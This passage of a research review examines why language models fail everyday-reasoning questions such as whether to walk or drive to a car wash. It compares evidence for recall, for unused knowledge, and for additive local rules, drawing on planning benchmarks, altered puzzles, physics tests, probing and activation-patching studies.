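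Valmeekam and colleagues have a better reply, which comes from giving GPT-4 the key that turned the disguised names back into the ordinary ones. Language models are good at translating between equivalent forms, so GPT-4 should have been able to rewrite the problem, as a person could, and solve the familiar version at roughly its ordinary rate of 35%. It scored only 10%, and confusing vocabulary can hardly be the whole reason.

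The o1 result is much less favourable to the recall view, and the group changed its position accordingly. Valmeekam and colleagues call earlier models approximate retrievers but o1 an "approximate reasoner", and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same line of research, draws the same distinction. To check that o1 had not simply seen Mystery Blocksworld before, the group made a new version that used random strings as names. The model still solved 37.3% of the problems, down from 52.8% with the older names. The prompts also switched from ordinary English to a formal planning language, so the new names may not account for the whole drop.

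On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 23.6%. If the chance of a slip were the same at each step, 97.8% accuracy on eight-step plans would imply about 92% on thirty-step plans, a much smaller drop. o1-preview may have learned something that worked only on small problems. But Valmeekam and colleagues also noticed that the preview version seemed to have a cap on how much reasoning it could write, which would hurt long problems most.

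### Famous puzzles made trivial

If a model retrieves the answer to the nearest familiar problem, making a famous puzzle easier should sometimes make the model worse at it. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. Earlier tests such as GSM-Symbolic, which changes details in school arithmetic problems, had kept the difficulty the same or raised it. Malek and colleagues instead created "unpuzzles" by editing 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible until the answers were obvious.

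In one of them, an island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour? Yes, because if each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, all 47 are maroon after 15 meetings.

The original puzzle has 13 purple chameleons instead of 15, and its answer is no. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to end up the same colour, the other two colours must both reach zero, which is possible only if their difference was a multiple of three at the start. With 13, 15 and 17, the differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all be the same colour.

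In the example that Malek and colleagues print, o1 correctly answered "yes" to the easy version but used the method for the hard one. It found a quantity whose remainder when divided by three stays the same after every meeting, saw that this didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that such an island was possible. Its answer didn't include the simpler solution, in which the purple and yellow chameleons just pair off.

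Across all 97 puzzles, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% correct on the originals to 17.5% on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human annotators found that 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers to the easy versions, and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, contained assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. Twenty of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were wrong and nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution.

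These scores could also mean that models are simply bad at trivial questions. Malek and colleagues therefore rewrote 64 of the easy versions with a new story and the same logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table gives the percentage correct on these 64 rewritten versions for five of the nine models.

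| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better once the story no longer resembled the famous puzzle. This is some of the best behavioural evidence for recall, because the resemblance changed while the logic and the answer stayed the same. Individual gaps are less certain, since a nine-point gap on 64 questions is only about six questions. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, drafted the new stories, which people then checked. The drafts may have used wording that is easier for models.

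Recall also explains only part of o1's errors, because o1 still missed about four in ten of the easy questions after the story changed. It may have recognised the old puzzle by its structure, or it may look for difficulty in any question that reads like a puzzle. The score of o3 on this set did not fall when the puzzles became easy, although it did fall on the full set of 97.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found a similar effect in Chinese. Slightly changing the conditions of elementary problems caused losses of more than 50%, which neither extra instructions nor worked examples repaired. The paper also notes that, in practice, a model shouldn't be too strict about users' typing errors. Someone who sees a famous puzzle with one number changed may reasonably suspect a typo and answer the question they think the writer intended, but a test of altered puzzles would count that answer as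 recitation.

### Edits that defeat the old method

A model may also recall a method instead of an answer. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests for this with competition-style mathematics problems. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), the original problems come from the hardest level of a standard collection, and each has a simple edit and a hard one. The original solution method still works after the simple edit but not after the hard one, even though the hard edit keeps the wording close to the original.

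Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The usual trick is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The trick still works if the last number becomes 200. A problem that asks for the sum of the squares looks much the same, but the pairs no longer have equal totals, so a model that applied the old trick would make a recognisable error.

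However, summing squares also takes more mathematics, and *MATH-Perturb* acknowledges that its hard edits demand more difficult skills. A lower score on them could reflect recall, a lack of skill or both. The errors are better evidence than the score. A wrong answer that exactly matches what the old method would have produced suggests recall, whereas an algebra slip in a suitable new method does not. The chameleon puzzle avoids this problem because its edited version is easier.

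### Physical concepts in grids

Physical knowledge is hard to separate from remembered text, because textbooks and encyclopaedias define every common concept in words. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) tried to separate them with PHYSICO, a test of 52 high-school concepts such as gravity, buoyancy and inertia. For each question, the model picks a concept from four options. In the verbal part, it is given a Wikipedia definition with the telltale names removed. In the abstract part, it is given three pairs of small coloured grids, and the change from the first grid to the second in each pair illustrates the concept. For gravity, a coloured shape might drop to the bottom of the grid.

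GPT-3.5 identified 97% of the definitions but only 24% of the grids in the main test set, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, which saw the grids as images, scored 45%, o1 scored 43%, and people scored 90%. On the recall view, the models do poorly on the grids because they know sentences about concepts such as gravity but can't recognise the concepts without those sentences.

But the grids also test perception, because a model has to work out which squares form an object and where the object went before it can recognize a concept such as gravity. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe what changed in 60 pairs, and its descriptions were right 86.7% of the time. Each question has three pairs, so if that rate applies to each pair independently, GPT-4o would describe all three correctly about 65% of the time. One or two correct descriptions may be enough to pick the concept,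 though, so perception probably explains some of the gap to human performance, but not most of it.

The researchers also tried to make models more familiar with grids, but scores did not improve. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they gave the extra training to small versions of Mistral and Llama 3, which were guessing both before and after it. DeepSeek R1's results suggest another source of error. It scored 30% on the main test but 55% on a second set made from existing grid puzzles. The researchers found that it looked for an exact rule to turn each grid into its partner, which the puzzles had but the physics drawings usually lacked. R1 may have lost marks by misunderstanding the kind of question. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

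### Collisions with altered laws

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, changed the physics instead of the format. They tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on computer-generated collisions. In one scenario, a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass and continues at the same speed, though under ordinary physics it should stop. In another, red objects can pass through others. The model first receives a few example videos with questions and answers, all following the altered law. It then receives the opening frame of a new video and must choose the outcome from four options. A model that only recalls ordinary physics should give the ordinary answer despite the examples.

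GPT-4.1 Mini behaved much like that. In the equal-mass scenario, it got 74% right under the ordinary law and 5% under the altered one. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the model was favouring particular wrong answers, presumably the ones that ordinary physics would give. Gemini 2 Flash adapted better, with 92% under the ordinary law and 71% under the altered one. But when the altered law applied only to red objects, its score fell to 16%.

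Among the 13 open models, Qwen2-VL scored above 90% in nearly every altered scenario, apparently by picking up the pattern from the text of the example answers and hardly using the videos. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with unrelated frames and kept the questions and answers, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every scenario. Qwen2-VL wasn't recalling ordinary physics, but its scores aren't evidence that it learned a new law by watching collisions.

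Unfamiliar laws can't be the only reason for the failures. In one scenario, a large, light object hits a small, much heavier one and bounces off. This breaks no physical law, but almost all the open models still did considerably worse than in the ordinary version. Many models also did badly on ordinary collisions before they had seen any examples, even though they could state the relevant law, such as that an elastic collision conserves kinetic energy. The recall view can explain this, since the statement of a physical law is itself familiar text, and so can the view that models have the facts but don't apply them.

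### Problems that nobody has published

The results that are hardest to explain by recall come from planning, where the recall view began. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, delivery by truck and the warehouse puzzle Sokoban. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks, while those in Valmeekam's basic set have at most five. The models used no outside tools, and a program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names in the problems with random strings.

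| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planning program | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of the ordinary problems than Scorpion Maidu, and nearly as many when the names were meaningless. A model that could only retrieve stored plans could not have done this.

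Still, a model might recognise a familiar domain behind the random names. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure, but never the remaining four. The random names lowered its score by seven problems in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If its success had depended on recognition, the loss should have been much larger in the second group. The written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced the plans, but these results don't suggest that recognition made the difference.

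Defenders of the recall view can reply that the model remembers methods. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch, which is a well-known strategy. Kambhampati made the related argument in 2024 that additional training on planning problems would only turn planning into memory-based retrieval. This reply has some merit, since reasoning models have practised on a great many problems. But a model that recalls a general strategy still has to apply it correctly to an arrangement of blocks it has never seen, as people do with a method learned from a textbook. If retrieval includes applying a strategy to new arrangements, the recall view no longer predicts that a model will fail when the problem changes.

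The evidence better supports the milder claim in *Embers of Autoregression*, since familiar words still help models that can manage without them. Every model in the table that could solve ordinary problems solved fewer when the names were random. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning on the disguised problems. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same of QwQ-32B, a smaller open model, which typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised Blocksworld problem.

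The prompts for these planning problems state every rule, including what must be true before each action, whereas in the car-wash question the model has to work out for itself that the car must be at the car wash. A model could therefore plan well even when the names are meaningless and still tell the user to walk.

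## The view that models know the physical facts but fail to apply them

According to the second explanation, a model that recommends walking to the car wash has learned that the car must be there and would state this if asked. It doesn't use this fact when giving advice, because the short distance influences the answer more.

In Jo's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs without added instructions. Each time, Jo followed up with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. It could hardly have done so unless it had learned that a car must be present to be washed. But the question is leading, as Jo acknowledges, because it points to the contradiction. "Are you sure?" would have been a fairer test.

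Some of the wrong answers are better evidence, because they mention the fact without such help. Jo counts about a tenth of the failures as this kind. For example, one reply recommended walking and added that the user could drive the car through the wash bay on arrival.

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, offers the same diagnosis for a broader set of 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. Five of the brainteasers involve implicit physical constraints, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, or whether to walk or sail to the dock where a boat needs repairs. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40.0% on these five, tied for the lowest score of any category. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got none right. Tang argues that the models know a car must be present for a repair but fail to activate that knowledge. That may be true, but *BrainBench* doesn't test the fact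 separately, so its scores don't show whether a model lacks the fact or fails to use it.

The category scores are also less precise than they look. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses per model works out to three, and the published category scores are consistent with three. Each model's score in a category is therefore based on fifteen answers. Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by about three points but lowered GPT-5.4's score on naive physics errors by 26.7 points, a difference of four answers.

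### Impossible tasks with plausible numbers

SaliTrap, the benchmark in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, distinguishes models that overlook a problem from models that notice it and carry on. Each of its 1,145 items asks for a plan or calculation that rests on an impossible premise. In one, a worker must move 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel, at most 8 kilograms per load, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. A correct response points out that the sand would run through the funnel instead of supplying the plan.

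The benchmark has four kinds of trap. The last column shows the 12 models' average *avoidance rate*, the share of items on which a model identified the problem and declined the task.

| Kind of trap | Example | Items | Average avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Carrying sand in an open funnel | 195 | 22% |
| Environmental mismatch | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field | 164 | 23% |
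| Temporal or physiological violation | Studying to raise the mark on an exam already taken | 301 | 31% |
| Rule mismatch | Paying at a supermarket with arcade tokens | 485 | 31% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall rate at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Both were among the four models used to select items that models fail, which if anything lowered their scores. Eight of the 12 models were below 30%.

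A question contains about six numbers on average. Models fell into all four kinds of trap more often when there were more numbers. The paper models the effect by letting each added number multiply the odds of recognising the trap by e^(−λ), where λ measures how strongly the number distracts and is never negative. This assumes that an extra number can never help, so the formula restates the idea without testing it. The data also have a weakness, because they compare different questions, and a question with ten numbers is probably longer and more complicated than one with three. A cleaner test would add numbers to a single question and change nothing else.

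### Models that notice the problem and comply

A grading model recorded whether each response showed awareness of the impossibility, and how early. In 44.0% of its responses, GLM-5.1 identified the problem early but still did the calculation or wrote the plan. This is some of the most direct evidence for the second explanation, because the model includes the relevant fact in its reply but doesn't act on it.

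The paper's headline figures are higher. It reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, and Kimi-K2 81.8%. But these percentages leave out every response in which the model noticed the problem and correctly declined. They compare responses that noticed early and complied only with responses that noticed late, after starting on the numbers. For GLM-5.1, the published rates imply that 7.0% of responses noticed late, while 27.1% noticed and declined. The share of all noticing responses that complied is then

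44.0 ÷ (44.0 + 7.0 + 27.1) ≈ 56%.

Kimi-K2's share is also about 56%, and Claude Opus 4.7's is about 17%. Some of this compliance may be reasonable, because a reply that warns about the funnel and then works out the number of trips would still be useful to someone who can find a bucket.

The researchers also retested four of the models on the cases in which each had noticed and complied. In one condition, they removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the underlying statement was physically realistic. The models answered correctly in 90.1% to 96.5% of cases. Claude 4.6 recovered in 94.1% of its cases, compared with 60.1% when it got the original question with a hint to check feasibility first. The paper concludes that the task had suppressed knowledge the models had.

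The conclusion is safe for these cases, but only because the original replies had already mentioned the problem. Failures in which a model never raised an objection would be a much better test of whether it knew the fact, but the researchers didn't ask about those again. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the problem but complied anyway on 13.2% of the benchmark, and it failed in other ways on about 41%. The follow-up questions also included no feasible tasks, so a model that called everything impossible would have had a perfect recovery rate.

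### Reading the constraint from a model's activations

A model might have the relevant information but never write it down. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for such information in the internal activations of two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 100 scenarios from HOB, the broader and looser of the two hidden-constraint benchmarks. They call this set "CORE100", but it is not the same as the human-validated CORE-100, which the same three researchers also worked on.

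As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. Li, Krishnan and Padman saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, just before the model would begin its answer. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means "Active" and a low one means "Removed". They tested each probe on scenarios it had not been trained on, where guessing would score 50%. The best probe for Qwen3-14B, at layer 27, scored 94.5%, and the best for GPT-OSS-20B, at layer 20, scored 88.0%.

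However, the probe's total correlated only weakly with the model's preference for the correct answer over the shortcut (0.125 in Qwen3-14B and 0.224 in GPT-OSS-20B). Li, Krishnan and Padman call hidden-constraint failure "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem", concluding that both models represent the constraint but make little use of it.

But the probes may have learned to recognise the edited words. HOB's Removed rewrites usually change much more than the constraint, often adding a new errand. A probe could learn what such rewrites typically look like, which would help it even on scenarios it had never seen. High scores at early layers also suggest this, because those layers generally carry more information about wording than about conclusions drawn from it. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe at layer 2 scored 82.0%, and one at layer 4 scored 87.5%, almost as high as the best.

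A classifier that uses only the words of each prompt, or only its length, would show how much of the 94.5% is due to wording, but the study reports no such baseline. Li and colleagues suggest running probes on CORE-100, where the two versions are nearly identical. That would be a much better test, though a probe could still pick up a general difference between words like "couch" and "lamp".

The weak correlation is also ambiguous. If the probe detects incidental wording, its total should have little to do with the answer. If the study measured the preference for the correct answer in each version, even a perfect model could show a weak correlation, because its preference would be strongly positive for both versions while the probe's total would be high for one and low for the other.

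### Copying activations between prompts

A probe can read information that the model itself never uses. To find out what affects the answer, Li, Krishnan and Padman used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. They gave the model an Explicit version of the question, which adds a sentence stating the constraint to the Active version, and saved the hidden state at the last token, at the layer where the probe had done best.
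2. They gave the model the ordinary Active version and replaced its hidden state at the same place with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers run and compared the probabilities of the correct answer and the shortcut.

The comparison uses the gap

*g* = ln P(correct answer) − ln P(shortcut),

which is measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. A gap of *g* nats means that the correct answer is e^*g* times as probable as the shortcut.

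| Model | Version patched | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Active | 1.40 | 7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | Removed | 1.66 | 0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Active | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3-14B, patching made the correct answer to an Active question about 2,400 times as probable as the shortcut, up from about 4 times. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. On the study's interpretation, Qwen3-14B's decision responds to information about the constraint when that information is strong enough, while GPT-OSS-20B contains the information but its later layers don't use it.

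The change in Qwen3-14B is large, but "repair" overstates it. On average, the model already favoured the correct answer before patching. The figures are averages over 100 scenarios, so they don't show how many wrong answers became right. The patch also replaced the entire hidden state, not just the part the probe reads. By layer 27 of 40, the model may have used the added sentence to work out most of its answer, in which case the patch would carry over a preference for "drive" along with any information about the constraint.

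GPT-OSS-20B's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. As a reasoning model, it may not yet favor either option at the end of the prompt, which would fit its small gaps before patching. Changing the hidden state at that point might do little even if the model later used the constraint in its written reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman also acknowledge that patching several layers at once might work where patching one did not.

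### Stating the fact and stating the goal

CORE-100 has a simpler test of whether models can use a constraint once it is stated. Its Explicit versions add a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", and matching control versions add an irrelevant one, such as a description of the couch's fabric. Compared with the irrelevant clause, the relevant one raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other models gained at most 7, but most of them rarely missed a constraint even without the added clause. The irrelevant clauses made almost no difference. The models that missed constraints could therefore often apply them when they were stated.

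Jo got a model to supply the constraint on its own. Jo instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work through four headings, Situation, Task, Action and Result (STAR), a format that job candidates use to structure interview answers. The instructions didn't mention cars. The model's success rate on the 100-metre question rose from 0 to 17 out of 20. In all 17 correct answers, the Task section was mainly about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it was about getting the person there.

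In another condition, Jo left out the four headings and gave the model facts about the user, including the make of her car and that it was parked in the driveway. The model got 6 of 20 answers right. Combining the facts with the headings raised this to 19, and adding further background raised it to 20. The facts included the car's location but, unlike the clauses in CORE-100, no requirement that it go anywhere.

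The STAR result is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had the necessary knowledge, because the instructions contained nothing about car washes. But Jo tested only one model on one question, with no Removed version. The four headings might have made the model recommend driving even if the errand were only to buy a gift card.

The STAR instructions worked much less well inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when the instructions were in a ten-line prompt. When they were in an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. The long prompt included the instruction to "lead with specifics", and Jo thinks this made the model give its conclusion before it had reasoned. One reply opened with the wrong answer,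 "Short answer: Walk.", then correctly identified the constraint as it went through the four STAR headings.

That reply supports Jo's explanation, but the long prompt also gave the model the role of a job candidate and added many other rules. Jo's three conditions can't show which of these differences hurt the model's performance.

Prompts also helped on SaliTrap, where three instructions to check feasibility raised the avoidance rates of GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 18 to 31 percentage points. The best one asked whether the tools, materials and conditions met the basic requirements of the task, and it raised GLM-5.1's rate from 25.9% to 57.4%. A more rigid instruction to give a verdict first and then continue or stop helped least. But every SaliTrap task is impossible, so a model that became more likely to reject any request, possible or not, would improve just as much.

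### Prompts tested on both versions

Li and colleagues show that a prompt can raise a model's overall score without helping on the problems where it should. On HOB, they told models to list the conditions necessary for the user's goal before answering. The share of all 500 prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. This gain came from the Removed scenarios, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On the Active scenarios, where listing the conditions ought to help, it fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both, from 71.8% to 82.4% on Active and from 58.9% to 70.9% on Removed.

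Li and colleagues tried three prompts with four models on CORE-100. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another to list necessary conditions, and the third to list the steps or resources that the goal required. They specified these 12 comparisons in advance. Twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹²), so they applied a stricter standard to the whole group. Only one improvement in selectivity met that standard, a gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 with the prompt to list steps or resources. Six of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

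A fourth prompt, excluded from the main comparison, asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's Active accuracy hardly changed, but it over-applied constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

These results contradict Jo's less than they seem to. Claude Opus 4.6 already answered every Active question in CORE-100 correctly, so prompting it to consider hidden constraints could not improve those answers. Few CORE-100 scenarios are of the car-wash type, so a gain on those alone would barely change the average. The CORE-100 results do show that such prompts are not a general fix, because most of the remaining errors in strong models come from over-applying constraints.

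### Very large losses in the probe study

Li, Krishnan and Padman tried the same kinds of prompts on the HOB scenarios and reported far worse effects. The table compares the changes in selectivity for the four models tested in both studies. The figures for the probe study combine its published changes in Active and Removed accuracy.

| Model | Step-by-step thinking: probe study | CORE-100 | Listing conditions: probe study | CORE-100 | Listing steps: probe study | CORE-100 |
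|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.59 | +0.01 | −0.48 | −0.02 | −0.52 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.46 | 0.00 | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.42 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.37 | −0.01 | −0.30 | +0.03 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.53 | 0.00 | −0.47 | −0.01 | −0.53 | +0.04 |

Nearly all of the loss is on the Removed questions. According to the study, the prompts make models mention the constraint whether or not it applies, and the models then act on it. As support, the study reports that at least 91% of correct answers in every test mentioned the constraint. But 84% to 96% of all answers did so, so most correct answers would have mentioned it even if mentioning it were unrelated to being correct. The criterion for a mention was also loose, since an answer only had to share two content words with the written constraint.

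Thinking mode had an even larger reported effect. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on Removed questions was 60% in the main test and no more than 4% with thinking switched on. Raising the thinking limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens made almost no difference to any of the four models tested.

Grading errors are one possible cause. Qwen3-32B graded every answer, using a prompt from the earlier HOB work. The study doesn't include that prompt, but the HOB grader received the constraint along with the question. If the grader was told that the constraint applied to Removed questions, it could have marked correct answers wrong, as GPT-5.4 did when Li and colleagues deliberately tested this mistake. Any such fault must have been mainly in the later runs, because the same study reports Removed accuracies of 51% to 87% without the added prompts.

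DeepSeek R1's figures suggest that something did go wrong there. The study notes that the thinking limit has no effect on this model, and R1 writes out its reasoning in any case, so the main test and the thinking test should have given similar results. But R1's accuracy on Removed questions was 76% in one and between 17% and 20% in the other. The table for the thinking test also contains an impossible accuracy of −0.02.

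The results for listing conditions also conflict with the HOB trial. In the HOB trial, the share of Removed questions that GPT-5.4 always got right rose by 12 points, but in the probe study its accuracy on Removed questions fell by 45 points. The two studies score answers differently and may have worded their prompts differently, but neither difference seems enough to explain the reversal. CORE-100's estimate is more reliable because it didn't need a grader that could misapply the constraint.

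## The view that models combine many local rules

The third explanation is that a model adds up many rules, none of which covers the whole situation. One rule might favour walking when a place is near, another driving when an errand involves a car, and a third whatever people usually advise for that kind of errand. On common questions, most of the rules favour the same answer, and the model appears to understand the situation. On a rare question, the rules conflict, and the model gives the answer with the most combined support, even if it is wrong.

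A model like this can handle questions unlike any in its training data because it can combine its rules in new ways. The fact that the car has to be at the car wash affects its answer, but only as one influence among several, when it should decide the answer. The alternative is a *world model*, an internal representation of the state of things and how they change, which a system can use to predict outcomes in new cases. A model that kept track of the car would predict that walking leaves the car at home, however short the walk.

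### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, whose exact probabilities researchers can read. They asked each model the car-wash question and a question about getting coffee, using the same 14 distances for both, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The sensible answer to the coffee question changes from "walk" to "drive" as the distance grows, while the sensible answer to the car-wash question is "drive" at every distance.

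The models wrote nothing. Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" after each prompt and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

*s* = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

This score is the *log-odds* of walking. It works like the gap in the patching experiments and is positive when the model gives "walk" a higher probability than the other answer. If those are the only two answers, the chance of "walk" is e^*s* ÷ (1 + e^*s*).

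If a model enforced the constraint, its car-wash score would stay flat and below zero at every distance. If distance and the constraint had separate, additive effects, the car-wash score would fall with distance as the coffee score does, but would be lower by a constant amount.

Suppose, for example, that in the car-wash question a distance of 100 metres contributes +5 and the constraint contributes −3. The total is +2, which gives "walk" a probability of about 88%. In the coffee question the constraint doesn't apply, so the total is +5 and the probability of "walk" is over 99%. If the car wash is two kilometres away and that distance contributes only +1, the total is −2 and the probability of "walk" drops to about 12%. The model now usually gives the right answer, but only because the distance cue is weaker; the constraint still contributes −3.

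The real curves look much like this. In all seven models, the car-wash and coffee curves have a similar shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97.

| Model | Car-wash score at 10 m | Coffee score at 10 m | Average gap between curves | First distance favouring "drive": car wash | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
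| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

The constraint moved every model towards driving, but in six of them the shift was too small to change the answer at short distances. Those six switched to "drive" only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although distance doesn't change what washing a car requires.

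GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, so on an ordinary test it would appear to understand the constraint. But the constraint shifted its score by only 2.5, less than it shifted the scores of four models that got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was right because its initial preference for walking was weak. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was +0.9, or about a 71% chance of "walk", so a small shift was enough to reverse it. Qwen3-32B's score shifted slightly more but started at +8.4. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote free-form answers to HOB's presence scenarios, it got only 31.7% right, the second-lowest score of 14 models. The prompts and format were different, but a model that reliably tracked where objects have to be should have done better.

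A simple sum only approximates these results. The gap for Qwen3-8B is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances, and in five of the seven models the gap at 10 metres is larger than the average. The constraint therefore has somewhat more effect when the car wash is close, where it is most needed. The correlations are also less informative than they look, because they measure whether two curves fall together but not how steeply each one falls.

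A model that enforced the constraint might not produce a perfectly flat curve either, because a long distance is another reason to drive and the model could become more confident as the distance grew. The falling curve of GPT-OSS-120B is therefore weak evidence by itself. The other six curves are much stronger evidence, because those models changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

Li and colleagues found similarly shaped curves when the user needed petrol or a new tyre. The tyre question's answer key is doubtful because it marks driving to the shop as correct when the user has a flat tyre, while CORE-100 treats a car with a flat tyre as unfit to drive. They ran two more sweeps, one varying the price of a cheaper business that couldn't do the job and the other varying how far the user would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again fell or rose together, but most models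 chose correctly at every value because the constraint had a large enough effect. A model that adds up influences can therefore give the right answer throughout a test.

All these scores describe an answer given immediately, with no written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would presumably not recommend after writing a few sentences about the journey. The sweep is good evidence about a model's initial leaning, which reasoning may later correct. Li and colleagues also limit their claims to behaviour, since several internal mechanisms could produce the same curves.

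### Arithmetic from overlapping rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such rules inside four older models (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J) as the models completed short sums such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models had neither memorised the answers nor learned a general procedure, such as the column subtraction that children learn.

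The researchers used activation patching to trace the answers in the smaller Llama 3 to about 200 neurons (single units whose activity depends on the input) in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was especially active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules concerned only one of the two numbers, such as whether the first was even. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

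No such rule can find the answer by itself, but several can together. Suppose a model is given 226 − 68, and one rule raises the scores of results between 150 and 180, another raises the scores of results that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of results below 165. Only the correct answer, 158, satisfies all three, so each rule needs to raise its score only a little.

Nikankin and colleagues checked that the neurons produced the answers by switching some off. Removing every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant sums by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still got most of them right because its other rules favoured the same answers. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed neurons of several types that all applied to a particular sum. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy almost to zero at every stage of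 training they examined.

They also compared sums that Llama 3 got right with sums it got wrong. In the wrong ones, the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker, even though there were more relevant neurons on average. The errors therefore didn't come from a shortage of rules. In the car-wash sweep, the relevant influence is similarly present but too weak.

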